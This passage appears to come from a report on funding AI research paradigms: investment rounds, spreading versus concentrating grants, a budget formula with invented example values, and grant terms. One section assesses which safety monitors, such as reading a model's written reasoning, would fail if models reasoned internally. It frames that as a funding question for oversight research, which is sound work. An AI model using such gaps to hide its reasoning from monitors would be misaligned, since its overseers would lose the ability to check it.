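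AMI Labs is the clearest bet against language models. The Express Tribune's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026) calls the financing a test of LeCun's view of them. But coverage of the round, like coverage of the other two companies, gives no date by which the company expects to beat a named rival. Asher Spector, a co-founder of Flapping Airplanes, at least named something measurable when he said that a 10% performance gain on every chip would be worth a great deal.

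You can't tell from the price of a funding round how likely investors think success is. AMI's new investors paid $1.03 billion for about 23% of a company worth $4.53 billion including their money. Ignoring later share issues and the wait for a return, they would break even on average with either a 5% chance that AMI will be worth $91 billion or a 45% chance that it will be worth $10 billion, assuming it is otherwise worth nothing.

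Investors can profit even when the technical claim fails. They may sell their shares early, or the company may switch to a different product and find a buyer, as Vicarious did with industrial robots. Nvidia backs both AMI and Flapping Airplanes and also sells chips to their mainstream rivals, so its investments are weak evidence of which approach it expects to win.

The money does show that people with access to the founders think the teams are worth backing. It also pays for experiments that might not happen otherwise, including the large training runs a new architecture needs. For a public funder, its most important effect is on the share $s$. AMI's billion makes another £10 million for the same kind of world model much less valuable, unless the grant pays for something investors won't, such as independent tests.

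### Diversity or concentration

*Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), the Computing Community Consortium's white paper with the six candidate paradigms, argues for spreading funding across approaches. It argues that companies concentrate on what already works because competition forces them to release products quickly. Neural networks survived the decades when they were unpopular largely on government money, which funders had deliberately spread because nobody knew which approach would succeed.

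The argument fits the history of neural networks well. But the white paper doesn't count the unsuccessful alternatives that governments supported, so it can't show how much diversity is worth paying for. Its authors are also mostly academics, whose field would receive the money. At least when a new design runs on GPUs, companies take more architectural risks than the paper suggests, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.

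Funders can benefit from approaches that fail to overtake the mainstream. Jensen and colleagues note that developers now use many techniques from earlier paradigms to make neural networks more efficient.

Others argue that a dominant method deprives alternatives of resources. Arlequin's Antoine Jardin told Butcher that language models "sucked the air out of the room" and left good ideas undeveloped. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Rojas cites a count of more than 40 research start-ups that have raised over $40 billion since 2024, which suggests that there is plenty of money for challengers with famous founders. The shortage is more likely to affect people without such reputations and ideas that need years of work on unfamiliar hardware.

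The case for concentrating funding is that small grants often can't settle whether an approach works. Small tests can miss weaknesses that appear only in large models, as MiniMax found. Fifty grants of £2 million might therefore produce fifty promising papers without showing whether any of the approaches works at scale. Bramhavar also saw DeepSeek's efficient models as evidence of what a concentrated group of very good people can do. Spreading money doesn't guarantee useful variety either. Yves Frégnac, a member of the Human Brain Project, complained that its many studies gave him only "bits of the brain".

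A funder should spread money across many approaches while tests are cheap, then concentrate it on the few that pass.

### Splitting a budget

Suppose each doubling of the money for a line of research adds about the same amount of progress. The best share of a budget $B$ for line $i$ is then

$$x_i = B\,\frac{p_i v_i}{\sum_j p_j v_j}$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that this line will lead and $v_i$ is the value of the extra progress if it does. The value should be low where others already spend heavily, because the funder's money changes little there. Here is a £100 million budget under a forecast for the early 2030s. The values are invented.

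| What leads | Chance | Value of extra progress | Chance × value | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A transformer or a close relative | 70% | 1 | 0.70 | £35 million |
| Another kind of neural network | 25% | 4 | 1.00 | £50 million |
| Something other than deep learning | 5% | 6 | 0.30 | £15 million |

If all three values were equal, the split would be £70 million, £25 million and £5 million. People who agree on the forecast can therefore disagree about the budget, and they should argue about how much difference their money would make in each line.

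Suppose ten candidates share equally the 25% chance assigned to other neural networks, which have £50 million. The funder could give £10 million to each of five, for a 12.5% chance of backing the winner. Or it could pay for ten first stages at £2 million each and keep £30 million for the candidates that reach the milestone. With the same 90% and 20% pass rates as before, this raises the chance of backing the winner to about 22%. On average, about two candidates would pass and the funder would spend about £37 million. About 15% of the time, more than three would pass and the money would run short, so the call should say in advance how the funder will choose between them.

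### Funders of AI safety

Because some safety methods depend on a model's design, a funder of AI safety also has to ask which research would outlast today's architecture.

| Safety work | What it depends on | What happens if the architecture changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's written reasoning | The model reasons in words, and the words reflect how it reached its answer | It fails if the model reasons in internal numbers |
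| Inspecting attention | Attention layers | It works only in the layers that remain |
| Finding concepts in a network's internal numbers | Researchers can record those numbers | The idea carries over to other neural networks, but much of the work has to be redone |
| Testing behaviour before release | Inputs and outputs | It carries over, but the results go out of date if the system keeps learning in use |
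| Limiting permissions and logging actions | Control of the computers the system uses | It carries over almost unchanged |
| Rules that apply above a set amount of training compute | Dangerous abilities need a lot of compute | They miss a method that needs much less |

Whether people can read a model's reasoning depends less on the transformer architecture than it may seem. A hybrid model with few attention layers can still write out its reasoning, and a developer could train a transformer to do more of its reasoning internally. Funders therefore need to forecast whether leading models will keep reasoning in words separately from whether they will remain transformers.

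Suppose a tool for reading written reasoning is worth 100 if models keep reasoning in words and nothing if they stop, while a tool for limiting permissions is worth 70 in either case. The reading tool is the better one to fund as long as the chance that models stop reasoning in words is below 30%. That chance could easily be below 30% over three years and above it over ten. A tool's dependence on today's models is therefore a good reason to fund it quickly rather than to reject it.

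Funders can also find out early which methods transfer to new architectures. Open-weight hybrids already exist, so researchers can run the same interpretability experiment on a transformer and a hybrid of similar size. The small recursive models from Sapient and Samsung don't write out their reasoning, so they would be an inexpensive way to test monitors that have to work without it.

For these funders, the gain $G$ from a new paradigm may be negative. If ARIA succeeds, many more groups will be able to afford powerful models, and controls on the most advanced chip factories will matter less. ARIA reasonably counts wider access as a benefit, but a funder worried about misuse might consider some of it harmful. That funder could still pay for safety tests of the new hardware without paying to speed up its development.

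### Terms for a grant

The checklist for new claims helps a funder choose between applications. These terms would help after the choice:

1. The contract states the claim in checkable form. The team can propose a new target, but the funder keeps the old one and scores both.
2. The rival is the best commercial system on the day of the test. An independent team updates this baseline every six months, and the funder reserves about 7% of the money for testing, as ARIA did.
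3. Energy and cost figures cover the whole system, including memory, data movement and cooling. The team labels every number that comes from a simulation.
4. Before the first payment, both sides write down the result that would end the project. The second payment depends on an independent test.
5. The milestone should be one that a future winner would very probably pass. If the result is close, the team gets one repeat, with the date and budget fixed in advance.
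6. A team that reports failure early gets six months of salaries to publish its results and find other work. Without this, the people who know most about a failing project have the best reasons to hide it.
7. Nobody who receives money helps to distribute it or sits on a panel that evaluates it. The funder publishes the names of the reviewers after the decision.
8. The team publishes its code, the number of settings it tried for its own method and for the rival, and its failed runs.
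9. The funder pays for a large version of a new architecture only after it has passed the checklist's test of size.
10. At the end, people who took no part in earlier reviews score the original claim. They count outside users separately from members of the project.
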